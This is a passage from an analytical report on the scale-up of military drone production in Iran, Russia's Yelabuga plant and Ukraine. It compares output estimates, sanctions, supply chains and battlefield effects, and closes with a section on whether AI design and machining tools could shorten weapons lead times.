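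The number of launches allows a rough check. American intelligence estimated in spring 2026 that Iran still had 40 to 50 per cent of its drones. If the rest were the 4,900 it had launched, Iran started the war with roughly 8,000 to 10,000, or more if bombing destroyed many in storage. At 150 to 250 a month, building that many would have taken about three to five and a half years, not counting exports to Russia. Output just before the war was therefore probably above 250 a month. But 12,000 a month is hard to believe, because at that rate Iran could have built the whole stock in less than four weeks.

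An Iranian general claimed in April 2026 that output of attack drones had risen tenfold in the seven months after the June 2025 war, according to Defense Mirror's *Iran Increased its Drone Production 10 -Folds* (2026). At that rate, output would have doubled about every two months, faster than American jeep production grew in 1942. The general had strong reason to exaggerate, but the Washington Institute reports that Chinese exports of batteries and fibre-optic cable to Iran rose sharply in the same months, and that Iran rebuilt its drone capabilities without large factories.

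Drone production also recovered faster than missile production after the 2026 strikes. According to Asia Times, the Pentagon claimed in April that it had destroyed every Shahed factory. But Cohen and Bertrand report in *Iran rebuilding military industrial base faster than expected, already producing drones* that Iran restarted some drone production during the first six weeks of the ceasefire. An American official told them that Iran could fully restore its ability to attack with drones in as little as six months. The Washington Institute estimated six to twelve months, assuming help from Russia and China.

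### Did sanctions fail?

Takshashila concludes that sanctions failed to constrain the Shahed's supply lines, and the size of Iran's arsenal supports this. Iran, a middle-income country, built enough weapons to fight the United States and Israel for 40 days and still keep a large reserve. New sanctions often came long after the goods had arrived. In November 2025, for example, the US Treasury acted against a network that had bought hundreds of tonnes of propellant ingredients for Iran since 2023.

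But for most of this period the sanctions had large gaps. The United States banned nearly all trade in goods with possible military uses, while the European Union and Japan allowed much of it under licence and left ordinary commercial goods largely unrestricted. The EU extended its controls to a broad range of drone parts and machine tools only in 2023. The UAE usually declined to enforce American and European sanctions, and China kept selling. Iran's success is therefore weak evidence about what a tight embargo would achieve.

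The argument that sanctions worked is based on how long Iran took and how much it still has to import. Iran took almost four decades to get from its first Scuds to the Kheibar Shekan missile. Sanctions explain only part of that time, because Iran also had to recover from the war with Iraq and train its own engineers. Sanctions may even have sped up the missile programme by making modern combat aircraft hard to buy.

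Iran's dependence on imports is clearer. Kasapoğlu argues that Iran can rebuild damaged buildings more easily than it can replace chemicals, specialised equipment and skilled teams. Many of the Chinese machine tools Iran now buys contain German or Japanese controllers, the computers that direct the cutting. CSIS sees this as an opportunity to tighten export rules.

Sanctions probably slowed Iran's missile production much more than its drone production. Making solid-fuel missiles requires large mixers and tonnes of particular chemicals, and inspectors can look for these because few suppliers sell them. The Shahed drone uses small engines and electronics that also have many civilian buyers, so when sanctions block one seller, Iran mostly switches to another.

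Sanctions also did little to slow expansion once Iran had working designs and trained people. Iran needed decades of experience with drones to develop the Shahed, but Russia began building it under licence within about a year, and an American company copied it. Someone starting today with a finished design could skip most of those decades but would still need a steady supply of parts.

Iran may have damaged its own supply of parts by launching more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE, which had been its largest source of imports. In late April 2026, less than three weeks after the ceasefire, Pakistan reportedly authorised re-exports to Iran through its territory.

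## Russia: the Yelabuga drone factory

Russia skipped most of the Shahed's development time by buying the finished design from Iran. It received its first Shaheds in August 2022 and used them in Ukraine the next month. In November a Russian delegation went to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal to build the Shahed-136 in Russia as the Geran-2, according to CSIS. The factory is in the Alabuga Special Economic Zone, near the town of Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. Outsiders estimate its output from satellite images, leaked documents and Ukraine's counts of the drones Russia launches.

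### From empty halls to regular production

The factory began with two halls of 38,000 square metres each, which builders had started in March 2021 for another project. Satellite images in *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) show that the exteriors were largely complete by April 2022 and that trucks were delivering equipment that August. By September 2023 a security wall surrounded the site, and vehicle and crate traffic suggested regular production.

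The August 2022 equipment may have been for finishing the buildings rather than making drones. Iranian visitors reportedly saw an "empty site" on 5 January 2023 (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023), so the November 2022 deal is a safer starting date. The factory supplied its first drones in April 2023, about five months after the deal, and reached regular production after ten months.

Starting with finished halls probably saved Russia seven to eleven months of construction, judging by images of later buildings, but it still had to equip the halls and train workers. A third hall of similar size took eight months to build and another twelve to start operating. A group of three warehouses took seven months to build and about nine more to start operating, while a smaller building took eleven months and then ten. The totals, 16 to 21 months, are close to the 18 months that an American aircraft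 plant needed in the Second World War.

### Iranian kits and Chinese parts

The contract called for 6,000 drones by September 2025, in three stages. Iran would first send about 600 drones for Alabuga to assemble. Alabuga would then make the airframes for roughly 1,300 more and fill them with Iranian parts. For the last 4,000 or so, it would supply the major components as well. These stages let the factory deliver weapons while it was still learning to make them. The first drones from Yelabuga were almost identical to Iranian ones except for a letter painted on the wingtips.

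The price works out to about $292,000 per drone, roughly eight times that of the American copy, but it also covered technology, equipment and training.

Russia replaced many Iranian parts with Chinese ones. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) reports that other Russian firms made warheads and anti-jamming units, but most of the electronics still came from abroad. When the Iranian satellite receivers ran out, Alabuga bought Chinese replacements. China has also reportedly supplied machine tools, and a CNN investigation found 34 Chinese firms in the supply network. Frontelligence, in *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*, concludes that only China could have made Russian production on this scale possible.

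Even the airframes depend partly on imports. A subsidiary of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, makes carbon fibre for them in the same zone. Rosatom says in *Stronger Fiber* that its new plant can make 5,000 tonnes of the raw material a year and has ended its reliance on foreign suppliers. But Meduza's *China secretly supplied 46 tons of drone-production materials to Russia* (2026) cites shipping documents from that year that show a Chinese state company sending the subsidiary 46 tonnes of the material under a customs code for civilian fibre. The Insider reports this was enough for about 1,300 drones, or roughly 35 kilograms each. At that rate, making 3,000 drones a month would take about 1,300 tonnes a year, well within the Russian plant's stated capacity. Either the plant is producing much less than Rosatom suggests, or some of its output isn't good enough or goes to other customers.

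A second factory, Kupol in Izhevsk, builds the Garpiya, its own version of the Shahed, with Chinese engines. Kupol made 2,000 in 2024 and had a contract for more than 6,000 in 2025, according to documents described in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* (2025). National totals often include these drones, so they overstate Yelabuga's output.

### What the output figures count

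Decoys make the figures even harder to compare. In 2024 Yelabuga began mass-producing the Gerbera, a plywood and foam drone that looks like a Shahed on radar and costs about a tenth as much. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (2024) reports that Russia planned to build 10,000 Gerberas by the end of that year, twice the number of Gerans. It also gives CNN's production totals for Gerans: 2,738 in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024.

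The estimate for the end of 2024 is from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, as reported by 112.ua. The 2025 figure is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of capacity, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russia can produce up to 2700 Shaheds per month*. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports both August 2026 figures, which also come from Ukrainian intelligence. The table spreads the 2023 total over April to December.

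| Period | Reported output a month | Decoys included? | Launches a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | about 304 | No | about 320 |
| January–September 2024 | 640 | No | about 444, to August |
| End of 2024 | about 2,000 | Unclear | about 2,300 in November |
| 2025 | 2,700 | No | about 3,160 strike drones in the last quarter |
| Early 2026 | more than 5,500 | Probably | 4,400 in January and 5,059 in February, with decoys |
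| August 2026 | about 3,000 jet-powered drones | No | Not counted separately |
| August 2026 | about 11,000 from all plants | Yes | 4,861 in July, with decoys |

Launch counts are a useful check on production estimates because Russia has often used its drones soon after making them. CSIS describes a drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after workers had installed its satellite receiver. But Ukraine may miss some drones, and its counts of attacks on cities leave out many drones used near the front.

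The launch counts support the 2023 total well. Albright and colleagues estimate that Yelabuga supplied about 2,900 of the drones launched that year, including the 600 Iranian kits. By the end of August 2024 their total had passed 6,000, a year ahead of the contract. They assumed that every drone launched after the first Iranian deliveries came from Yelabuga, which ignores drones from Kupol and may put the date slightly too early. But CNN's totals also put Yelabuga past 6,000 before the end of September 2024.

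The 2025 figure also looks sound. Russia launched 54,538 long-range drones that year, and about 60 per cent of those in the last quarter were strike drones rather than decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). That makes about 3,160 strike drones a month. If Kupol built 500 of them a month, as its contract implies, Yelabuga built about 2,660, which almost exactly matches the Ukrainian estimate.

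Citing leaked Rosatom documents, Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia's secret drone math* that more carbon fibre could allow 28,000 extra airframes a year and raise output by 78 per cent by 2029. If both numbers describe the same increase, Russia was already making about 36,000 airframes a year, or 3,000 a month.

The figure of 5,500 drones a month in early 2026 almost certainly includes decoys, since Russia was launching only 4,400 to 5,100 drones of all types a month. Comparing it with the 2025 figure of 2,700 strike drones a month would therefore overstate the factory's growth, making output appear to double in about eight months.

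Ukrainian intelligence has overestimated production before. In May 2025 it told *The Economist* that Russia was making 300 Shaheds a day, but launches averaged about 115 a day in the first half of that year, according to Re: Russia's *A War of Attrition in The Skies* (2026). By August 2025 the agency's deputy head put production at just over 220 a day, including decoys.

### Two years of growth, then a plateau

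Yelabuga's output of strike drones doubled in about eight months between 2023 and 2024. If the figure of 2,700 describes mid-2025, the next two doublings took about six months each, and the doubling time averaged seven months over the whole period. At that rate, output grew more slowly than American tank output did in 1942, but far faster than American shell output has since 2022.

Launches then stopped growing for at least half a year, averaging about 5,340 a month, including decoys, from June to December 2025. Anokhin suggests that production had reached its limit or that parts were scarce, and adds that drones with cameras and radio links need trained operators. Re: Russia points to a shortage of launch sites. That may limit the size of a single attack, but it can't explain an average of about 175 launches a day, because Russia launched 948 drones in about a day in March 2026.

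In April 2026 Russia launched 6,583 drones, 4,335 of them strike drones, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). The number of strike drones was 37 per cent above the monthly average in late 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. Total launches reached around 7,500 in May, then fell by more than a third by July.

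### The switch to jet engines

Launches fell as Russia was changing its main product. Cheap Ukrainian interceptor drones had become good at destroying the slow, propeller-driven Geran-2. Russia first put a jet engine in the existing airframe, creating the Geran-3, but the airframe was too weak for hard manoeuvres at high speed. Engineers had to design new airframes, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which meant reorganising the production lines.

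Russia began serial production of the Geran-4 in January 2026. By August it was making about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month, according to Ukrainian intelligence. If that is right, the changeover was very fast, helped by the factory's existing trained workers and suppliers. Launches do not yet confirm that rate. Welsch wrote in August that Russia had used jet-powered models only sporadically, though attacks on the Odesa region early that month relied almost entirely on the Geran-4.

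Welsch thinks the switch probably caused the drop in launches, and that a shortage of jet engines slowed the switch. Aris (2026), in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month*, instead describes Russia as making the jets in addition to the Geran-2. Welsch's explanation fits the launch counts better, but Russia was also sending more of its older drones to the front.

The estimate that all plants made 11,000 drones in August is even harder to reconcile with the number launched. Russia launched fewer than 5,000 at cities and infrastructure in July, so making 11,000 a month would have left about 6,000 a month for storage or the front. Ukrainian intelligence put Russia's reserve of Gerans at only about 6,200. The 11,000 figure may be closer to the plants' capacity than to their actual output.

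Russia can't make the jet engines itself and buys them from China for $35,000 to $40,000 each, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* (2026). At 3,000 drones a month, the engines would cost at least $105 million a month, and within 17 months Russia would have spent more on them than on the whole deal with Iran.

Russia is still expanding the site. Satellite images showed five more production halls by September 2026 (Zoria, 2026, *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*). If equipping them takes as long as it did for earlier buildings, they will start operating between June and September 2027. Any increase in output will also depend on engines and other imported parts.

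### Students, foreign women and North Koreans

The factory recruited much of its workforce from people with little experience and few choices, rather than using the compulsory powers Russia had taken in 2022. Students from the zone's polytechnic college built drones alongside recruits from Alabuga Start, a programme aimed at young foreign women. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that recruiters did not tell them they might work on attack drones. If drone work came up, recruiters mentioned a reconnaissance model, supposedly for civilian use, that another company made in the same building.

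Many of the women came from Africa and were between 18 and 22. Recruiters had promised some of them jobs in construction or hospitality, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026).

In November 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans by the end of the year to work shifts of at least 12 hours for around $2.50 an hour. Bermudez and colleagues counted 67 finished housing blocks near the factory, enough for about 20,000 people, but satellite images can't show who lives in them or whether the North Koreans came.

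Like Willow Run, Yelabuga relied on inexperienced workers, but its product was much simpler, so it could put them to work sooner.

### Ukrainian strikes

Ukrainian drones first struck the site in April 2024. Launches fell from about 410 a month before May to 371 a month between May and July, then rose to 790 in August. Albright and colleagues list several possible reasons for the dip, including stockpiling and trouble getting parts, so the strike may not have caused it. In December 2024, a warehouse fire destroyed drone parts worth $16 million, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

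Ukraine struck again on 23 April 2025 and said it had damaged the factory. Russia launched far fewer drones that month than in March, but most of the month had passed before the strike. Launches recovered to about 4,000 in May and a record of almost 6,300 in July, so any damage had little lasting effect on output.

Ukraine seems to have had more success against missile production, at least briefly. In early 2026 it hit a missile plant and a microelectronics factory that supplied several types of weapon, and Russian missile launches fell to about three a day by April. But in July Russia launched 376 missiles, more than in any earlier month of the war. Yelabuga is probably harder to disable because it has many halls, a second factory makes similar drones, and its most important foreign suppliers are in China.

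The strikes have forced Russia to spend more on protecting the site. It had hung metal netting over the first two halls in 2023, and by September 2026 it was building about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops, according to *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). In October, *Russia fortifies Shahed drone plant against Ukrainian strikes* (Kliszcz, 2026) reported stronger defences around the factory. Yelabuga is still within reach of Ukrainian drones, which hit Nizhnekamsk, an oil-refining town in the same region, on 3 December, according to *Locals report smoke near a Russian aircraft plant* (Zoria, 2026).

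### Russian FPV drones

Long-range drones are a small share of Russian drone production by number. Most others are small models used near the front, including FPV drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Separate figures for FPVs are scarce. Aris cites an estimate of 2 million Russian drones of all kinds in 2025, roughly double the year before. The long-range drones launched that year equal less than 3 per cent of that total.

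The growth rate is uncertain. Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. If so, output grew by about a third in 2025, and at that rate it would take more than two years to double. If Aris is right, output doubled in one year.

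## Ukraine: from workshops to millions of drones a year

Ukraine reports that it built at least 4 million drones in 2025, up from a few thousand in 2022. The 2025 figure is twice Aris's estimate for Russia. Most of the Ukrainian figures come from ministers and the president, who are asking allies for money to buy more drones. They often quote capacity or orders as if these were output.

### Output, capacity and deliveries

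Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives the usual series of annual figures, including 800,000 drones for 2023. *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026) gives 600,000 for 2023 and just 2,000 for 2022, while the British defence think tank RUSI puts 2022 at 3,000 to 5,000. The delivery figures come from *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (Zadorozhnyy, 2025), which quotes the defence minister.

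| Year | Drones of all kinds made | FPVs delivered | Claimed capacity a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,000–5,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 600,000–800,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.2 million | – |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 3 million | 4 million drones (June) |
| 2026 | over 7 million planned | – | over 8 million FPVs (January); 10 million drones (July) |

If we take the higher figure for 2023, output doubled in about eight months between 2023 and 2024 and in about 14 months the year after. Over the two years it doubled about every ten months, the same pace as American aircraft production between 1939 and 1944. FPV deliveries grew a little faster, doubling in about nine months between 2024 and 2025. From 2022 to 2023 output doubled every six or seven weeks, but it started from so few drones that this rate means little.

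The totals count every drone equally, whatever its type or price. Savchii and Schönborn give average prices of $500 for an FPV, $15,000 to $25,000 for a heavy bomber drone and up to $40,000 for a reconnaissance aircraft. A firm that makes $1 million worth of drones could therefore report 2,000 FPVs or about 50 bombers. FPVs make up most of the count, so the national total is a poor measure of how many drones of other types are made.

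Official claims about Ukraine's 2026 drone production have risen during the year. In April the defence ministry planned for more than 7 million drones, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). In June President Volodymyr Zelensky expected about 10 million, according to *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (Kostenko, 2026). A month later he said that Ukraine already made 10 million a year and would reach 20 million. *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (TechRadar, 2026) describes the 10 million figure as production capacity.

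The latest estimate is from 27 November, when Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPVs in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. This is one man's estimate in an interview, and it is very close to the capacity officials announced in January.

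Government purchases allow a rough check. In October, according to RBC-Ukraine, the defence ministry said that FPV deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times their earlier level and that it had already ordered 54 per cent more FPVs than in all of 2025. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, presents this as a jump in production, but the ministry was describing deliveries, and a rise to 3.7 times the earlier level is an increase of 270 per cent, not 370.

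The ministry's procurement agency delivered just over a million FPVs between January and July 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence has supplied 1 million FPV drones* (2025), and a total of 2.4 million by the end of the year. That suggests it had delivered about 1.6 million by the end of September. If the ministry was comparing the same months, it received about 5.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of 7.7 million a year, which supports Firsov's estimate.

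The orders support it less well. If the agency ordered about 2.4 million FPVs in 2025, 54 per cent more would be only 3.7 million. Some deliveries may have come from older orders, or the 3.7 figure may describe only recent months. FPV output for 2026 is probably between 5 and 9 million.

Capacity has usually been well above deliveries. In June 2025 the then defence minister said that manufacturers could make 4 million drones a year and that the army had received up to 1.5 million so far, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says* (2025). By January 2026 official capacity for FPVs alone was over 8 million, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). But an interview in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026) put it at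 up to 5 million, so the official figure may include drones that makers lacked the money and parts to build.

### Volunteers, workshops and new rules

Ukraine first got drones in large numbers by importing them. The Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study of the industry, reports that the country imported about 530,000 in 2022, almost all from China. Many were camera drones made by the Chinese company DJI. When DJI stopped selling directly to Ukraine and Russia that April, buyers turned to unofficial sellers. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, volunteer networks bought and modified drones for the troops and built their own. Ukrainians also turned racing drones into the first FPV weapons.

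Demand rose in 2023, when Ukraine was running short of artillery shells. That year the government waived value added tax and customs duties on imported drones and components, and let drone makers earn up to 25 per cent profit on state contracts. Recorded imports of components more than quadrupled between the first and second halves of the year. The number of drone makers rose from 7 in 2022 to 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. More than 160 firms now make FPVs.

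Making drones also became profitable. Euromaidan Press cites a Polish study that found the industry lost over 2 billion hryvnias in 2022. In 2024 it earned a profit of 13.8 billion hryvnias on revenue of up to 100 billion (about $2.3 billion).

Small workshops could find customers because brigades bought drones directly. A workshop could sell a brigade a small batch, learn which drones had failed and change the next batch. In 2023 a city could pass 10 to 100 per cent of the income tax it collected to military units registered there, and the units spent much of this money on drones. The government ended these transfers around the start of 2024 by moving the tax revenue to the central budget.

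By mid-2025 the government was giving brigades 2.5 billion hryvnias ($60 million) a month for their own purchases. Some brigades could not spend the money because they had nobody trained in procurement. The procurement agency therefore opened an online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, where units choose drones and the agency handles the contract and payment. A fifth of the drones the agency has bought since July 2025 have gone through the marketplace, according to Ukrinform's *DOT-Chain Defence забезпечує постачання 20% безпілотників від Агенції оборонних закупівель* (2026). Mukhina (2026) reports in *What do front-line units pick most...* that items in stock arrive in about eight days.

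Another scheme, ePoints, gives units points for hits that officials confirm on video, which the units spend on drones and other equipment. In 2026 they used it to order more than 181,000 items worth 14 billion hryvnias, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). That is a small part of Ukraine's drone spending, but the scheme's data now influence much larger purchases. Since March 2026 the ministry has used battlefield results to rank drones, and the general staff bases its orders directly on the ranking and units' requests.

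Foreign governments have paid for much of the growth. Ukraine's defence industry attracted $6.7 billion of foreign support in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). The "Danish model", in which an ally pays a Ukrainian manufacturer directly for weapons for Ukrainian forces, brought in more than $2 billion that year.

### Why an FPV is easier to multiply than a tank

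An FPV drone has a frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, a warhead and a few electronic parts, while the M2A4 light tank had 2,800 different parts. Workers can assemble an FPV at a bench with screwdrivers and soldering irons, so a new maker needs a room, some trained people and a supply of parts. Hundreds of firms can expand at the same time without waiting for presses, cranes or a new building.

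Design changes are also cheap because few of the tools are specific to one model. Ford's workers had to scrap jigs and fixtures when the B-24 changed, but an FPV workshop can install a different radio in the next batch. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026) reports that engineers work alongside combat units and return modified drones to the front within weeks. They have to work that fast because a new jamming technique can make a radio useless within a month.

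The difficult manufacturing happens in other factories, mostly in China. Chinese firms were already making motors, batteries, cameras and chips in huge numbers for civilian products, so Ukraine could order parts without waiting for factories to be converted. A country that had to build the motor and chip factories first would need years longer, even if it could assemble drones just as quickly.

### How Ukrainian the drones are

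Ukrainian firms assembled about 95 per cent of the drones the defence ministry supplied in 2024, and ChinaTalk's interviewee put the share at 99 per cent in 2026. These figures cover only assembly, but Savchii and Schönborn also estimate the Ukrainian share of each type of component and how high it could go within a year.

| Component | Ukrainian share | Possible within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | 100% |
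| Radio control links | 70% | 100% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% |
| Electric motors | 12% | 50% |

Even these figures overstate Ukraine's independence, because a part counts as local if a Ukrainian firm assembles it. Militarnyi adds that Ukrainian firms make almost no digital video equipment or daytime cameras. Ukraine also doesn't make motor magnets on an industrial scale, so a Ukrainian motor may contain Chinese magnets. Tax rules discourage firms from making motors in Ukraine, because they can import finished motors tax-free but must pay value added tax on magnets they import to make their own.

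China's share of component imports fell from nearly 90 per cent by value in early 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to the Snake Island Institute, and EU suppliers provided most of the rest. The real fall may be smaller, since Ukrainian firms also get Chinese parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland. Of the 30 manufacturers the institute surveyed, 29 still imported parts from China.

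The import records also cast doubt on the production figures. They show $17.6 million of drone components in 2023, or $22 for each of the 800,000 drones Ukraine says it built. Makers bought almost all their parts from China at the time, yet $22 would hardly pay for four motors and a camera. For 2024 the figure is $62 a drone. Either the records miss a lot of trade, such as parts that arrived by post or under other customs codes, or Ukraine built fewer drones than it reported.

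China has tightened its export rules several times since 2023, and in September 2024 it restricted motors, cameras, flight controllers and radio modules. In the institute's survey, 12 of the 30 firms reported delays. Russian buyers made the shortages worse. The founder of TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, was trying to buy the whole output of a Chinese motor factory, but Russians bought the factory before he could finish the deal. It made about 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 FPVs.

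Ukrainian output still grew by about 80 per cent in 2025, so the Chinese restrictions have raised costs and caused delays without stopping production. They are weak evidence of what a full embargo would do, because China never imposed one. The Ukrainian state still buys complete DJI drones, and it doubled its supply of such models in early 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Doubles Multicopter Drone Procurement in Early 2026* (2026).

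### Money, pilots and jamming

Officials estimate that Ukraine's whole defence industry could make $55 billion of weapons in 2026. The state budget has $16.5 billion for developing and buying them, and foreign aid fills only part of the gap. The value of drone contracts still doubled from a year earlier, to 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $7.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026).

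Some of the available money is also slow to turn into weapons. Powers reports that in October 2026 Ukraine had not yet used €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to it by the end of the year. Just Security found that some units wait months for equipment that is outdated when it arrives, which suggests the eight-day deliveries help mainly with products already in stock.

Drones don't reach units evenly. Euromaidan Press cites an October 2025 estimate that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. If Ukraine had 100 brigades, that year's deliveries of 3 million would have covered 2,500 a month for each. Some units must have received far more than others, or many of the drones were in storage or unfit for use. Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half of their drones before flying them. In 2026 the ministry began a trial that guarantees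 front-line units a minimum number each month.

Every ordinary FPV also needs a pilot for its whole flight, and usually other people to prepare and arm it. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* cites an estimate of 10,000 drones used a day. To use 8 million FPVs a year, Ukrainian crews would have to fly about 22,000 a day, from positions close enough to the front for Russian drones to target the crews.

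Operators' training matters as much as the number of drones. Savchii and Schönborn give a hit rate of 20 to 50 per cent, depending on the operator's experience. At those rates, an experienced pilot hits as many targets with 200 drones as a novice does with 500. A country that doubled its drone output but gave the extra drones to beginners would get much less than twice as many hits.

Jamming is one reason so many drones miss. Both sides now fly some FPVs on a long optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries the signal, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. Around the end of 2025, about 15 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs used fibre, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in some Russian units, according to Euromaidan Press. Fibre then became scarce too, and world prices rose so quickly in 2026 that the ministry had to let manufacturers adjust the prices in existing contracts.

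### What the drones achieved

Ukrainian officials credit FPVs with 60 per cent of Russian losses in 2025. The ministry counted nearly 820,000 targets hit by drones of all kinds that year, or about one hit for every 3.7 FPVs delivered. That is plausible given the hit rates, although units had an incentive to report as many hits as they could. According to Firsov, Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war and now have two to four, because drones spot and attack anything larger.

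Drones have also replaced some air defence missiles. Ukraine built about 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and was making up to 1,000 a day by early 2026. Just Security puts the price of one widely used model at about $2,500, a tiny fraction of the price of a Patriot missile. It also reports that interceptor drones shot down 70 per cent of the Shaheds destroyed in the Kyiv region in February 2026.

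Long-range strikes are much less efficient. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones against a well-defended target, about ten usually get through, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At $50,000 a drone, Ukraine spends $500,000 to $750,000 for each one that arrives. That can still be worthwhile against an oil refinery, and Russia has too many such sites to defend them all.

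A surprise attack can achieve far more with fewer drones. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 FPVs at several Russian airbases and said it had damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft. Its agents had spent over a year secretly moving the drones close to the bases, so the operation depended on people inside Russia as well as cheap weapons.

RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* agrees that drones now cause most Russian losses, but argues that they do so with a lot of help from other weapons. Minefields slow Russian troops, and the threat of artillery and missiles forces them to spread out. Without these, Russian armour could mass and rush through the area that drones cover before the pilots could stop it. Drones made up for part of the shell shortage, but Ukraine never stopped using artillery, so the war can't show how well drones would work alone.

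Drones have also been better at stopping Russian advances than at holding ground. Russia kept taking territory in 2025, often by sending a few soldiers at a time through gaps between thinly held Ukrainian positions. Ukraine is trying to fill some of these gaps with ground robots, and its forces received nearly 15,000 of them that year. About 90 per cent of the robots in use carried supplies or evacuated the wounded. Soldiers still did most of the work of holding trenches and clearing buildings.

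## Whether AI design and planning tools could shorten lead times

A Ukrainian workshop can change its drones within weeks because other factories make the difficult parts. A new producer of engines, missiles or shells has to design parts and tools, program machines, find suppliers, equip a plant and train workers. AI can already do some of this work much faster than people, but that makes the first weapon arrive sooner only if the remaining steps could not proceed until the work was done.

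### Design and machine programming

AI could save the most design time when a weapon is new. The 1950s schedule for a typical American fighter allowed 24 months for experimental models before the manufacturer could order production tooling. That time covered drawings and calculations, which AI can speed up, as well as building and flying aircraft, which it can speed up much less.

Copying a proven weapon leaves less design work for software to save, but the amount can still be large. Ford needed a thousand tool designers for almost a year after it received the B-24 drawings. Software that found the contradictions in those drawings within days would have spared Ford much of that effort, but builders were putting up the factory during the same months, so it may have shortened the lead time by less.

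Designers can also make a part easier to manufacture. A deep, narrow pocket in a metal part needs a long, thin cutter, and the cutter's holder may hit the part before the tip reaches the bottom. Widening the pocket might let an ordinary shop make the part on a machine it already owns. An AI tool that checks every part for such problems could save weeks of correspondence between designers and factories.

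*MillBill* (2026) describes an AI agent that does some of this checking while it programs machine tools. A language model chooses the operations, cutters and cutting speeds. Conventional geometric software then calculates the cutter's path, simulates the cut, compares the result with the design and returns any errors to the model. It also reports any areas that no available cutter can reach.

In a simulated test on 100 parts, MillBill left 97.4 per cent of the surface within 0.1 millimetres of the design. The best agent that wrote its own geometry code, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 94.3 per cent. The geometric software reached 97.0 per cent without a language model, so the AI's decisions added only 0.4 percentage points. An inspector could still reject a part for one bad surface, and a purely geometric simulation can't show a cutter bending or a part slipping in its clamp. But the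 results suggest that computers could soon do most of the programming for ordinary parts, leaving people to check the first piece.

Faster design also shortens lead times only if the customer can buy sooner. According to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*, the Navy is exploring AI-assisted design for its next attack submarine but does not expect to buy the first one before 2040. Finishing the design five years early would not bring that date forward unless the Navy changed its budget and found room in a shipyard.

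### Layout, suppliers, scheduling and inspection

Engineers can simulate a plant to test different machine layouts and find where half-finished parts would pile up. This may raise the ramp rate more than it shortens the lead time. Chrysler's engineers planned the layout of the Detroit tank arsenal while builders were preparing the site, so the building would not have been finished sooner even if they had planned the layout in a day.

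Supplier search is another good task for AI, which can compare a drawing with the equipment lists of thousands of firms. But the buyer still has to approve any firm the AI finds. The US Navy has about 27,000 submarine suppliers, and officials told a symposium in November that they had cut certification times by up to 60 per cent in some areas (Gossrow, 2026, *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*). They did this largely by removing administrative barriers. Search also doesn't help when no suitable supplier exists, which was the problem for American drone makers looking for motors made outside China.

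Scheduling software can recalculate a whole production plan whenever a delivery is late. During the Second World War, it might have helped planners move steel to the track makers earlier, so that fewer tanks sat waiting for tracks, but it could not have increased the supply of alloy steel.

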